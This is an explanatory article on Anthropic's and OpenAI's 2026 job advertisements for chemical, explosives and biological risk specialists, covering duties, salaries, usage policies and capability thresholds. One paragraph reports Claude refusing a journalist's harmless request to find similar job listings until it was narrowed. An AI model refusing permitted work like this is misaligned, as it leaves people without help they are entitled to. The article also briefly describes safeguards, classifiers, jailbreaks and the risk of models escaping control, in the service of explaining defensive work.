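# Anthropic's and OpenAI's job advertisements for chemical, explosives and biological weapons specialists (March 2026)

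## What was reported in March 2026?

On 17 March 2026 the BBC's technology editor, Zoe Kleinman, reported that the American AI company Anthropic was looking for a weapons specialist. Anthropic had advertised on LinkedIn for a "Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives", and said the work was meant to prevent "catastrophic misuse" of its AI. Its rival OpenAI had a similar vacancy for a researcher on biological and chemical risks.

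Both companies offer AI models that will discuss chemistry with almost anyone, and both wanted people who knew enough about weapons to stop customers from using the models to make them. According to The Jerusalem Post's account of the BBC's report, the jobs paid up to $285,000 a year at Anthropic and up to $455,000 at OpenAI. The high pay and a job title that sounds alarming out of context help explain why a recruitment notice became international news.

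### The two companies

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The company is based in San Francisco and is a public benefit corporation, which legally commits it to a stated public purpose alongside profit. Its main product is Claude, a family of large language models. These are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to answer questions, draft documents, write code and, increasingly, carry out long tasks with little supervision.

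OpenAI, also based in San Francisco, makes ChatGPT, a similar chatbot that brought chatbots into common use after its release in late 2022. The company's stated aim is for general-purpose AI to benefit all of humanity. The reported vacancy, *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks*, was on its Preparedness team, which works on threats from AI that could become extremely severe.

Claude and ChatGPT are general-purpose models. The same model that helps a student balance an equation has also learned a good deal of professional chemistry, and it usually can't check who is using it. The companies therefore have to decide in advance which questions their models will answer, and they need people who can tell harmless questions from dangerous ones.

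### Weapons, explosives and dual-use knowledge

Specialists group weapons of mass harm as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN). A chemical weapon poisons people, as chlorine gas did in the First World War. A biological weapon uses a living organism, or a toxin from one, to cause illness, as the anthrax spores mailed in the United States in 2001 did. A nuclear weapon gets its energy from splitting or fusing atoms.

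Radiological weapons are easy to confuse with nuclear ones. The best-known kind is the dirty bomb, or radiological dispersal device, which uses an ordinary explosive to spread radioactive material, without a nuclear detonation. The blast would hurt people close to it but could not flatten a city. The contamination could make streets and buildings unusable for a long time and frighten far more people than it injured.

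High-yield explosives are powerful enough to cause mass casualties or large structural damage. They are not part of CBRN, but AI companies' rules often list them beside it, and the two categories overlap in dirty bombs, which use explosives to spread radioactive material. This is why Anthropic wanted candidates for *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* to know how high-yield explosives apply to dirty bombs, the qualification that reporters quoted most. Someone reviewing suspicious questions about explosives presumably has to notice when they turn to radioactive material.

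Nearly all of the relevant knowledge is dual-use, meaning it serves legitimate science or industry but could also be used for a weapon. A chemist who develops pesticides has to know how poisonous a compound is to people and how long it lingers after spraying, because farm workers will go back into the field. Someone planning a poisoning would want to know the same things. A mining engineer asks how much rock a charge will break and how far away the crew must stand, and someone planning to attack a building has much the same questions. People with legitimate and harmful purposes may use identical wording, so a typed question seldom reveals the intention behind it.

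Both companies treat this as a hard problem. In an advertisement for a different job, a manager who writes rules for model behaviour, OpenAI asked where legitimate scientific inquiry ends and information that could enable misuse begins. Anthropic wrote in *Policy Design Manager, Conventional Weapons* (2026), a notice for a related post, that a clear line is hard to draw because the same components can be used in civilian engineering and in weapons systems.

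The companies' answer is safeguards, a term for everything that limits misuse of a model after its release. A company trains the model itself to refuse certain requests. Outside the model, it uses filters to block dangerous questions and answers, monitors traffic for suspicious patterns, bans accounts, and sets rules about who may use what. A careful chemical supplier does something comparable when it checks a new customer's credentials, limits the quantity it will sell and reports an odd order. Anthropic's team that does this work is also called Safeguards.

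Safeguards can fail by blocking too much as well as too little. Konrad (2026) gives a small example in *Why Are Two Of The Biggest AI Startups Hiring Chemical Weapons Experts?* While reporting on the Anthropic vacancy for the newsletter Upstarts Media, Konrad asked Claude to help find similar jobs at other AI companies, and Claude refused until Konrad narrowed the search. The request was harmless. Such a refusal wastes a few minutes, and wrongly answering an attacker could do far more harm, but a pesticide chemist who meets these refusals every day has a real complaint.

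### From a January listing to a March story

Anthropic had been advertising the job for about two months by the time it became news.

- 13 January 2026: the posting date on the earliest known copy of Anthropic's *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* (2026), on the job-search site MisuJob.
- 21 January: Konrad wrote about both companies, after a reader replied to an earlier newsletter with the Anthropic listing. OpenAI's vacancy at that point was a different and apparently more senior one, "Research Lead, Chemical & Biological Risk".
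- About 11 March: Anthropic posted the advertisement on LinkedIn. The date comes from Cyber Daily's *5 years of experience required* (2026), an Australian report of 18 March that put the posting "roughly a week" earlier.
- 17 March: the BBC published its story. Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026) summarised it the same morning, and the trade press followed within hours with Capacity's *Anthropic scrambles to avoid ‘catastrophic AI misuse’ with weapons expert hire* (2026).
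- 18 March: the news reached the business press in Australia, through Cyber Daily, and in New Zealand, through B2B News' *Anthropic hires weapons expert to block AI misuse* (2026).
- By 21 March: Anthropic had given a fuller explanation, which appeared in Mashable's *Anthropic wants to hire a weapons expert. Its not what you think* (2026).
- 1 and 28 April: new posting dates on further copies of the listing. The first was on the job board Aplyr, where Anthropic offered the post in San Francisco or New York. The second was on the site of the Public Affairs Council, a professional association, where Anthropic offered it in San Francisco or Washington.

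The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on the recruitment, *Anthropic and OpenAI Hire Weapons Experts to Prevent AI Misuse* (2026), is dated 13 March, four days before the BBC's report. An AI system wrote the entry, so the date is weak evidence that anyone reported the story before the BBC that month. The monitor classifies the recruitment as a "hazard", its term for a situation that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. The hazard is the possible misuse of the models, and the entry presents the hiring as a response to it.

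The offices listed in different copies of the advertisement help to explain why a January job looked new in March. The MisuJob copy lists San Francisco and Washington. Mashable, working from the LinkedIn advertisement, describes a manager based in New York, and an undated copy on the job board WorkWay lists New York and San Francisco. The duties are the same in every version, and so is the salary wherever a copy gives one. Anthropic therefore seems to have advertised one job under two sets of offices, and people in March probably saw the later version. The April dates could mean that the company had not yet found anyone or that it wanted more than one person, but job boards also renew their dates for unrelated reasons, so the dates are a poor guide to how the search was going.

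One can only guess why Konrad's article drew so little attention in January. Most of it was open only to paying subscribers, and the BBC has a much larger audience. Anthropic had also become much more prominent by March because of a public quarrel with the American military.

### What the companies said the jobs were for

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mashable that the company's usage policies prohibit anyone from using its products to develop or design weapons, and that the new manager would join the Safeguards team, which is "responsible for preventing misuse of our models". B2B News reports that the company told the BBC the position resembled others it had created in high-risk fields. Later advertisements support this. In July, Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 Anthropic openings for work against misuse, including one for an analyst of radiological and nuclear harms.

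The January text of Anthropic's advertisement is better evidence of the job's purpose than the spokesperson's statement, because it was written before the press took an interest. A company under scrutiny has every reason to describe its hiring in reassuring terms. The advertisement presents the work as keeping dangerous technical knowledge from misuse while allowing beneficial applications. "Policy" in the job title means the company's rules about what its models may help with, and the manager would inform those rules and the systems that enforce them. OpenAI's notice describes a similar purpose. The researcher would design tests of what a new model can do in dangerous fields, including CBRN, so that the company's leaders have reliable results when they decide whether to launch it.

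Some of the coverage was less precise than the advertisements. Semafor wrote that Anthropic's hire would help the company train Claude, but the ten duties Anthropic listed do not include training. They concern testing, threat models, monitoring and guardrails. "Training" suggests that a weapons expert would teach the model about weapons, and some of the unease about the job came from that idea.

Anthropic's dispute with the military made the job advertisements even easier to misunderstand. The company had refused to let the Department of Defense use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. According to Mashable, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk and banning the Pentagon from using its technology after a six-month phase-out, and Anthropic went to court. OpenAI meanwhile accepted an agreement with the department, with limits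 that it called stricter than those in any earlier deal for classified work, according to Cyber Daily. These events concerned how a government may use AI models in war, while the two vacancies concerned what anyone else might do with them. Readers who saw both stories in the same fortnight could understandably have thought that an AI company was recruiting people to make weapons.

Correcting that mistake leaves three questions open. One is whether such hiring is necessary, or, as Konrad put it, "why now?" The answer depends on whether a model can give a would-be attacker much that a library or search engine cannot, because if it can't, the specialists are guarding against very little.

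Some coverage also questioned whether the work is safe. In the BBC's report, the technology researcher Stephanie Hare asked whether AI systems should ever handle weapons information. The Jerusalem Post mentioned a related warning that a company trying to stop a model from giving out such information may expose the model to more of it.

The last question is who oversees the work. The Jerusalem Post notes that no international treaty governs the use of AI in connection with chemical or radiological weapons, and companies have had to devise their own policies, staffing and technical controls. The public learned about one of these measures from a job advertisement in March 2026.

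## What would Anthropic's chemical weapons and explosives manager do?

The ten duties in Anthropic's advertisement fall into four kinds of work: testing what information the model can provide, writing threat models and rules, reviewing traffic and building detection tools with engineers, and responding quickly to requests that look dangerous. All of them concern chemicals and explosives, which the company abbreviates to "C/E".

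### The work itself

Anthropic wants the manager to design tests of what a model can do with chemical weapons, explosives and "energetic materials", which are substances that release stored energy very quickly, such as explosives and rocket propellants. Someone has to write the questions, decide beforehand what a dangerous answer would contain, and mark the results. A generalist would struggle with the marking, because they might be alarmed by a fluent answer that would fail in any laboratory, or miss the one detail an amateur lacked in an answer that looks like dull textbook material.

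The manager would also look for the limits of the model's knowledge of dual-use chemistry, and agree with other teams on safety benchmarks, fixed sets of tests for comparing one model with the next. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), Anthropic's account of its Safeguards team's methods, describes testing in high-risk fields with government bodies and private firms. These tests measure uplift, meaning how much more a person can do towards a harmful goal with the model than with the other tools available. A model that repeats unpleasant material found in any library gives little uplift.

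A threat model is a written account of who might cause a harm, by which steps, and where an AI model could help them. Anthropic expects the manager's threat models to cover obtaining materials, production, and turning the product into a weapon. Writing down the steps presumably helps because some are harder than others. If most would-be attackers fail at one step, help with that step matters far more than help with the others, and the company can concentrate its tests and filters there.

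The manager then has to turn this knowledge into "actionable safety requirements". An experienced chemist may see at once that a question does not fit the job a customer claims to have. Engineers need that judgment written as something a program can check, and reviewers need rules that they would all apply in the same way. Anthropic describes much the same task in its September notice for the related post on conventional weapons, which involves turning an expert's judgment into rules that both software engineers and enforcement staff can use.

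The manager would also follow new threats and advise on changes to the policy, since rules go out of date. Anthropic says in its *2026 Usage Policy update*, published in October 2026, that the new version draws on patterns of misuse it had observed over the past year, including in weapons development.

The manager would review "traffic", meaning customers' requests and the model's answers, for breaches of the rules. They would also work out how to detect and reduce misuse in the answers, and help software engineers build the detection systems. No team could read all the traffic. Anthropic says its classifiers, separate models that look for forbidden material, must handle trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Software therefore picks out a tiny share for people to examine. A specialist can tell the engineers what the software should look for and judge what it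 has caught, much of which will be innocent. Anthropic tells users in its current rules that being blocked does not by itself mean they have broken the policy.

Only one of the ten duties concerns emergencies: "rapid response to escalations involving dangerous C/E queries". An escalation is a case that a filter or a junior reviewer passes up because it looks serious or is too hard to settle at that level. The manager would have to decide quickly whether the user is a student, a professional or a danger, usually without knowing who they are. According to Anthropic, the Safeguards team can respond by steering the model's replies during a conversation, stopping the model from answering in a narrow set of cases, warning the user, or closing the account. Closing an honest explosives engineer's account would harm the engineer, so accuracy matters as well as speed. Anthropic asks for someone who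 can balance "rigorous scientific standards with rapid threat response".

The Safeguards team works closely with the people who train Claude, although training is not one of the manager's duties. Anthropic says that when tests or monitoring reveal harmful answers, the two groups can change the training or the standing instructions that a released model receives. The manager's findings could therefore affect how Claude behaves.

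### Who could apply

Anthropic said a good candidate might have a PhD in chemistry, chemical engineering or a related field, with a focus on explosives, other energetic materials or chemical weapons. They might also have "5–8+ years" of experience in chemical weapons or explosives defence, such as detection, protection and disposal. Anthropic also listed knowledge of dirty bombs and a record of turning technical knowledge into safety policies or guidelines.

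Some news outlets presented these preferences as requirements. Cyber Daily put "5 years of experience required" in its headline, and B2B News wrote that the advertisement called for at least five years. Anthropic listed both the doctorate and the years of experience under "You May Be a Good Fit If You" and encouraged people to apply even if they did not meet every point. The formal minimum was a bachelor's degree or an equivalent combination of education, training and experience, with the number of years depending on the level of the appointment. A bomb-disposal officer without a doctorate could have applied, but would probably have competed against people who had one.

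Experience at certain organisations counted as an advantage. Anthropic named two international bodies by their initials:

- The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons. Its inspectors visit chemical plants, and its experts investigate reports of chemical attacks.
- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It also advises governments on guarding radioactive sources, including those in hospitals and factories.

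An OPCW inspector has to judge whether a plant that makes ordinary products could be hiding a weapons programme. An AI company faces a similar problem with dual-use questions, though the inspector can examine the site in person. Anthropic's advertisement also mentioned the IAEA, whose work on radioactive sources bears directly on dirty bombs, as well as defence contractors and national laboratories. National laboratories are government research centres, and some of the American ones study explosives as part of their work on nuclear weapons.

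The remaining, more practical advantages included familiarity with chemical databases, molecular modelling software, the rules on controlled substances, and responsible disclosure, the practice of reporting a weakness to those who can fix it before making it public. Knowing the databases would help with measuring uplift, because a tester who knows what a chemist can already look up can better judge what the model adds. Anthropic also wanted people who could explain technical matters to non-specialists. Most of the manager's colleagues would presumably be engineers and policy staff who know little chemistry.

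### What changed between January and April

The duties and salary were the same in every version of the advertisement. Anthropic offered $245,000 to $285,000, plus equity and benefits. The versions differed in the offices they listed and the order of the text.

| Version | Location | Place of the paragraph on "catastrophic misuse" |
|---|---|---|
| January | San Francisco or Washington, "remote-friendly" with travel | After the qualifications |
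| March | San Francisco or New York | Before the duties |
| 1 April | San Francisco or New York | Before the duties |
| 28 April | San Francisco or Washington | Before the duties |

The "remote-friendly" label appears only in the January version. Even then, Anthropic expected all staff to spend at least a quarter of their time in an office.

Anthropic also moved the paragraph explaining what the job is for. In January, the advertisement went straight from a description of the company to the duties, so applicants read about "weaponization techniques" well before the sentence about preventing catastrophic misuse. In the New York version, Anthropic put the explanation first, under the heading "About this Role". The paragraph's wording did not change, and the move could as easily reflect a new template for job advertisements as damage control after the BBC's story. Cyber Daily was already quoting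 the paragraph on 18 March.

Anthropic also slightly changed the minimum qualifications. In January it asked for a bachelor's degree "in a related field or equivalent experience". By 28 April it had split this into separate lines on education, field of study and years of experience, and added training as another way to qualify. The new wording was clearer but didn't make the job noticeably easier or harder to get.

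Nothing public shows whether Anthropic filled the post. Its January listing on MisuJob is now closed to applications, which could mean the company hired someone or only that the listing expired. Companies seldom announce appointments at this level, and a chemical weapons specialist may have good reasons to keep a new job private.

### Anthropic's two explanations

Anthropic told the BBC that the role resembled others it had created. This is plausible, because the company was testing its models for chemical and explosives risks by August 2025 and ended its account of that work with an invitation to join the Safeguards team. In July 2026, a spokesperson gave Axios a fuller version of this answer, saying that Anthropic regularly hires people who understand such harms to "stress-test our systems" before a model's release.

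The spokesperson also said the job titles name the exact harm because Anthropic needs that precision to recruit the right people, Axios reported. This makes some sense, since a specialist in explosives defence might well scroll past a vacancy for a "trust and safety manager". The drawback is that most people who saw the title in March had no reason to know what the job involved.

The usage policy bans weapons development, as Anthropic told Mashable, but the current version allows exceptions for certain government customers. Anthropic may agree different restrictions with them to suit their public mission and legal powers, if it judges the contract and safeguards adequate. This provision does not exclude weapons, but it does not apply to the ordinary customers whose requests the manager would review.

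### How explosives came into the rules

Chemical weapons and high-yield explosives make an odd pair in a job title, but Anthropic had already put them together in its usage policy.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect in June of that year, covered weapons in a single clause. The clause barred users from producing, modifying, designing, marketing or distributing "weapons, explosives, dangerous materials" and other systems meant to harm people. It was in a section that also covered illegal drugs and human trafficking. The policy did not separately mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so the same wording applied to a homemade firearm and a nerve agent.

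Anthropic announced a revision of its usage policy on 15 August 2025, and it took effect a month later. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, published on a website that tracks changes in companies' terms, reproduces the new wording. Users could not "synthesize, or otherwise develop, high-yield explosives" or CBRN weapons, or the materials that go into them. The revision also explicitly banned designing ways to deliver weapons and evading the legal controls on buying them. Anthropic had already banned explosives, but the revision put the most powerful ones in the same clause as CBRN weapons.

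Customers could easily have missed this. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), which announced the revision, summarised "some of the changes", including new rules on hacking and looser ones on political content, but left out the change on weapons. Three days earlier, Anthropic had used the abbreviation CBRNE, in which the E stands for high-yield explosives, for one of the fields in which it measures uplift. By the time it advertised for a manager in January, Anthropic was naming high-yield explosives alongside CBRN weapons in both its rules and its testing.

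Grouping chemical weapons with explosives makes sense if the concern is the number of people an attack could kill. The truck bomb in Oklahoma City in April 1995 killed 168 people, many more than died in the nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway a month earlier.

Anthropic has since changed the wording again. In its *Usage Policy* (2026), in effect since 12 November, the clause on CBRN weapons covers "explosive or improvised explosive devices" and no longer mentions high yield, so a small homemade bomb now comes under the same clause as a nerve agent. Anthropic presented most of that year's changes as clarifications and did not explain this one. One possible reason is that "high-yield" is hard for reviewers to apply, since people who ask about explosives do not always say how large a blast they mean.

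## What would OpenAI's biological and chemical risk researcher do, and why is the pay higher?

OpenAI wanted an engineer to build and maintain tests of whether a new model could help someone make a weapon. It did not ask for knowledge of weapons in its advertisement, *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks*. The pay is probably higher because OpenAI generally offers more to people who build and test models than to people who write rules for them, even when the rules concern chemical weapons.

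### Testing for dangerous abilities

OpenAI's Preparedness team is responsible for measuring what the company's newest models can do, keeping the protections against misuse strong enough, and setting targets for those protections under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own safety rules. The researcher would mostly do the measuring. OpenAI wanted someone to "own the scientific validity" of its tests, which it calls capability evaluations.

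A valid test measures what it is supposed to measure, which is hard to achieve. A model might do well in a multiple-choice biology exam and still be little use to someone whose experiment keeps failing. Another might score low only because it refused half the questions, and a user who got past the refusals could get correct answers from it. Either result could mislead OpenAI about how much protection the model needs.

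The researcher would define four parts of each test:

- The dataset is the collection of questions or tasks that the model has to attempt.
- The rubric is the marking scheme.
- The grader applies the rubric. This can be a person, but a large test produces more answers than people can comfortably mark, so engineers often use another AI model.
- The threshold is the score at which the company should start to worry. If it is too low, OpenAI will restrict harmless models, and if it is too high, the warning will come late.

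OpenAI also wanted the researcher to maintain old tests "so they don't stale or silently regress". A test can go stale when its questions appear in a new model's training data, or when recent models all get nearly full marks and the scores no longer separate them. A silent regression is a fault that nobody notices. For instance, a software update might cause the grader to mark correct answers wrong, making a new model look safer than the last one. People could easily miss this because they hope for low scores on tests of dangerous abilities.

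The researcher would also write up the results, including for system cards, which AI companies publish to describe a new model's abilities and risks. OpenAI wanted this evidence to be "auditable", meaning that others could check how the team reached its result, and reliable enough for leaders to trust during "high-stakes launches". Commercial pressure makes that trust important. Shibu (2025) reports in *OpenAI Is Prepared to Pay Someone $555,000* that OpenAI had reserved the right to "adjust" its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without protections. Leaders considering such a change would need to know how far they could rely on the tests.

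The other, broader duties included looking for new risks, building systems to run the tests on a large scale, and helping develop good practice for AI safety testing.

Apart from the title, the advertisement barely touches on biology or chemistry. It mentions CBRN once, alongside cyberattacks, as an example of a dangerous field. OpenAI seems to have first written it for a more general job. *Researcher, Preparedness* (2026), posted on 21 January, has the same listing number, duties and qualifications. By mid-March OpenAI had added biological and chemical risks to the title, and without that change the job might not have appeared in a story about weapons experts. But the team was already interested in the subject, as OpenAI had advertised a similar post, *Research Engineer, Preparedness (Biology/CBRN)*, in March 2025.

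### Who OpenAI wanted

OpenAI's advertisement did not ask for a chemistry degree, experience with weapons or a minimum number of years in any field, and it did not mention explosives. Several headlines and summaries nevertheless treated the two vacancies as the same kind of job. Cyber Daily said both companies were looking for chemical weapons experts, though the same article quoted OpenAI's request for "exceptional research engineers". Semafor wrote that major AI firms were hiring explosives experts and that OpenAI had "a similar job".

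Suitable candidates might have done research engineering in machine learning, in which programs learn from data. They might also have monitored such systems in use or built applications on language models. OpenAI wanted people who knew about AI safety, could carry a project from start to finish, and had a "red-teaming mindset". Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or misbehave. Experience of it, whether or not it involved computers, was an advantage. Applicants also had to be "US persons", a legal category wider than citizenship.

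A chemist could still have applied, because OpenAI accepted experience in "another technical domain applicable to AI risk". But a chemist who could not write software would have struggled with most of the duties, and a good engineer could have done much of the work without having studied chemistry. Unlike OpenAI, which wanted an engineer who could measure risks, Anthropic wanted a weapons specialist who could write policy.

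An engineer can make a test reliable but may not know whether its questions matter. OpenAI presumably expected the researcher to get this knowledge from colleagues or outside advisers. In its notice for another job on the same team, *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, the company says that building evaluations might include working with experts in the relevant field, inside or outside OpenAI.

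### How much more OpenAI offered

OpenAI's top salary was about 60 percent higher than Anthropic's, and the difference between their lowest salaries was much smaller. Cyber Daily reported that OpenAI's job paid "almost double" Anthropic's, which is true only if one compares OpenAI's highest salary, $455,000 in the BBC's figures, with Anthropic's lowest, $245,000.

The table compares each published figure for OpenAI's job with the $245,000 to $285,000 that Anthropic offered.

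| Source and date | OpenAI's base salary | Lowest salary compared with Anthropic's | Highest salary compared with Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2026, under the earlier title | $310,000–$460,000 | 27% higher | 61% higher |
| BBC, March 2026, as reported by The Jerusalem Post | Up to $455,000 | Not given | 60% higher |
| OpenAI, June 2026, copy on a job board | $295,000–$445,000 | 20% higher | 56% higher |
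| Axios, July 2026 | $295,000–$445,000 | 20% higher | 56% higher |
| OpenAI, undated copy on another job board | $310,000–$460,000 | 27% higher | 61% higher |

The lowest pay OpenAI advertised was higher than the highest Anthropic advertised, though by the summer the difference was only $10,000. The top of OpenAI's range was $150,000 above the bottom, compared with $40,000 for Anthropic, so a newly qualified engineer and a well-known researcher could have received very different offers for the same OpenAI job.

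The BBC's $455,000 does not match the top of either range. The BBC also gave the salary as £335,000, which was worth roughly $446,000 at the exchange rates for 16 and 17 March in Pound Sterling Live's *U.S. Dollar / British Pound Historical Reference Rates from Bank of England* (2026). That is very close to the $445,000 in the summer listings. The BBC may have printed one wrong digit or converted a correct dollar figure at an out-of-date rate. The comparison with Anthropic hardly changes either way.

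These figures exclude equity, a stake in the company, which both companies offered on top of salary. OpenAI also offered performance bonuses to eligible staff. Neither advertisement gave an amount for these extras. A large grant of shares could outweigh the difference in salary, so the advertisements do not show which job paid more overall.

### OpenAI's other openings

OpenAI has advertised several other jobs dealing with the same dangers, and their salaries help to explain the pay gap. OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager, Chemical & Biological Risk* (2026) is the closest to Anthropic's job, and a better comparison than the one reporters chose. It appeared on a job board on 7 March, ten days before the BBC's report. The manager would write rules for how models should handle dual-use science, and sort chemical and biological risks into categories that engineers can use in training and monitoring.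 OpenAI wanted strong expertise in chemistry, biology, biosecurity or a related field.

OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* role requires at least eight years of technical work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. The specialist would consider how a determined attacker might misuse a model, plan tests around that, and judge whether the findings were serious. They would also run OpenAI's "bio bounty" programmes, which reward outside researchers for finding weaknesses in the safeguards against biological misuse. Most of the duties concern biology, despite the broad CBRN requirement.

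In January, Konrad had come across a more senior vacancy at OpenAI, *Research Lead, Chemical & Biological Risk*. The research lead would design the whole set of protections against severe chemical and biological misuse, and make the difficult technical decisions about them. OpenAI asked for experience with deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, and with building safeguards on a large scale. It listed background knowledge of biosecurity only as "nice to have".

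Two further OpenAI jobs fall between technical and policy work. The *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* would work out how people might misuse the models in biology, cyberattacks and planning violence, and how the models might escape human control. The *Product Policy Biosecurity Policy Manager* job, from mid-2026, involves improving the company's rules and working with public health bodies and life-science organisations.

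| OpenAI job | Main experience wanted | Base salary |
|---|---|---|
| Research lead, chemical and biological risk | Deep learning and large-scale safeguards | $460,000 |
| Researcher, frontier risk mitigations | Machine learning and AI safety | $295,000–$445,000 |
| Threat modeler | Threat modelling or risk analysis | $325,000 |
| Biosafety red-teaming specialist | At least eight years of CBRN work | $158,400–$320,000 |
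| Model policy manager | Chemistry, biology or biosecurity | $207,000–$295,000 |

The most likely explanation for the pay gap between the two March jobs is that OpenAI was paying for machine-learning skills, though neither advertisement gives a reason for its salary. OpenAI does not appear to have paid more than Anthropic for every kind of work. Its salary range for a policy manager started $38,000 lower than Anthropic's and ended only $10,000 higher. The red-teaming specialist job requires the most experience of weapons risks but has the lowest starting salary in the table.

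Other jobs on the Preparedness team fit this explanation. In the summer, a research job in frontier risk mitigations, which is not specifically about weapons, had the same salary range as the biological and chemical risk job. So did a job studying AI systems that improve themselves, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*, which described the salary as "senior machine-learning engineer money".

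The subject may still affect the pay. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* lists a range of $380,000 to $500,000, well above the range for the biological and chemical risk researcher, although both jobs are for engineers on the same team. But the cybersecurity job also calls for significant experience of building safeguards, so seniority could explain the difference.

The best-paid of these posts was Head of Preparedness, which OpenAI advertised in December 2025 at $555,000 plus equity. Rogelberg (2025) rounded the figure down in *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman warned applicants that the job would be stressful. Shibu reports that the new head would run the tests for dangerous capabilities and decide what to do when a model exceeded the company's limits, which could mean delaying or redesigning a product.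 The head would therefore use the researcher's results directly in these decisions. OpenAI filled the post in February 2026 with Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*.

The researcher vacancy stayed open for longer. Axios still described OpenAI as hiring for it in July, but by late August a copy of the advertisement on an investment firm's job board was marked as closed to applications. OpenAI's careers page still lists researcher jobs in cybersecurity and risk mitigation, but not this one. OpenAI may have filled the job or stopped looking.

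## Why do the companies fear their models could help make weapons?

Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models answer some hard laboratory questions better than most specialists do. Neither company can rule out that such answers would help an amateur make a known biological or chemical weapon, so both act as if they would. It is less certain how much the models help. In a trial published in February 2026, beginners with chatbots did not do significantly better in a real laboratory than beginners with only the internet. However, the chatbots dated from mid-2025, and newer ones are more capable. Most of the public evidence concerns biology. There is less on chemical weapons, and the evidence on explosives comes mainly from police investigations.

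### The thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set out how capable a model must be before it needs stronger protection. These rules create much of the work described in the March advertisements, because someone has to test each new model against these thresholds.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers kinds of weapons that already exist. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, describes the danger as individuals or small groups with limited resources using a model to gain access to such weapons. CB-2 covers new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Here Anthropic has in mind better-equipped attackers, such as a team with expert backing.

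Anthropic applies its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections to a model at CB-1. Classifiers check conversations in real time, and staff vet any customer who wants an exemption from these checks. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request that get past the safeguards, and fixes the ones it learns about. It guards the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could use them to run a copy without the classifiers. Weaker models get the lighter ASL-2 protections, such as training to refuse harmful requests.

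It is less clear what extra protection CB-2 would bring. In February the only current measure Anthropic listed against novel weapons was continued monitoring of its models' capabilities, though it said it might later use classifiers and other methods from ASL-3. The company has since revised the threshold, according to the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026). MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's public evidence from outside, describes CB-2 as the point where a model lets a well-resourced team do without the extremely specialised expertise that a novel weapon requires.

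OpenAI puts biological and chemical weapons in one category with two levels, High and Critical. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines a model as High if it could give "novice" actors meaningful help in creating known severe threats. A model is Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. High and Critical are therefore close to Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2, respectively.

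Under the Preparedness Framework, a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. GPT-6 Astra is rated High for biology and chemistry but Critical for hacking, so OpenAI had to restrict and monitor its own staff's use of the model.

Radiological and nuclear weapons fall outside Anthropic's two thresholds. Anthropic covers them in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 to comply with a Californian law and other regulations. Explosives, which are named in the job title that made news in March, do not appear in Anthropic's summary of either document or in the name of OpenAI's category, so they have no published threshold.

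### Where the current models stand

Both companies first applied the stronger protections in 2025. In May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. It said in the model's *System card* (2025) that it could not rule out the relevant level of help. A month later Fortune (2025) reported OpenAI's warning that its coming models might enable even people with no scientific background to create dangerous agents. In July OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it was treating ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer, as High.

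The most recent judgements are similar.

| Model | Date | Company's judgement on chemical and biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Reaches the non-novel threshold, CB-1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | High, but not Critical |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | Does not reach the novel threshold, CB-2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | High |

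The judgement on Opus 5.5 comes from Anthropic's system card for that model. OpenAI published its latest judgement on 17 November in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubted that either model deserved to be called Critical in biology but was "not so confident".

Anthropic has found CB-2 harder to judge as its models improve. It placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 but called the decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again placed the next version below CB-2, with some uncertainty. Smaller models are easier to judge. Anthropic thinks Claude Sonnet 5 would give only limited help to people who could not otherwise make such weapons.

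The distinction matters to customers because Anthropic sells the same model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos, which has looser ones.

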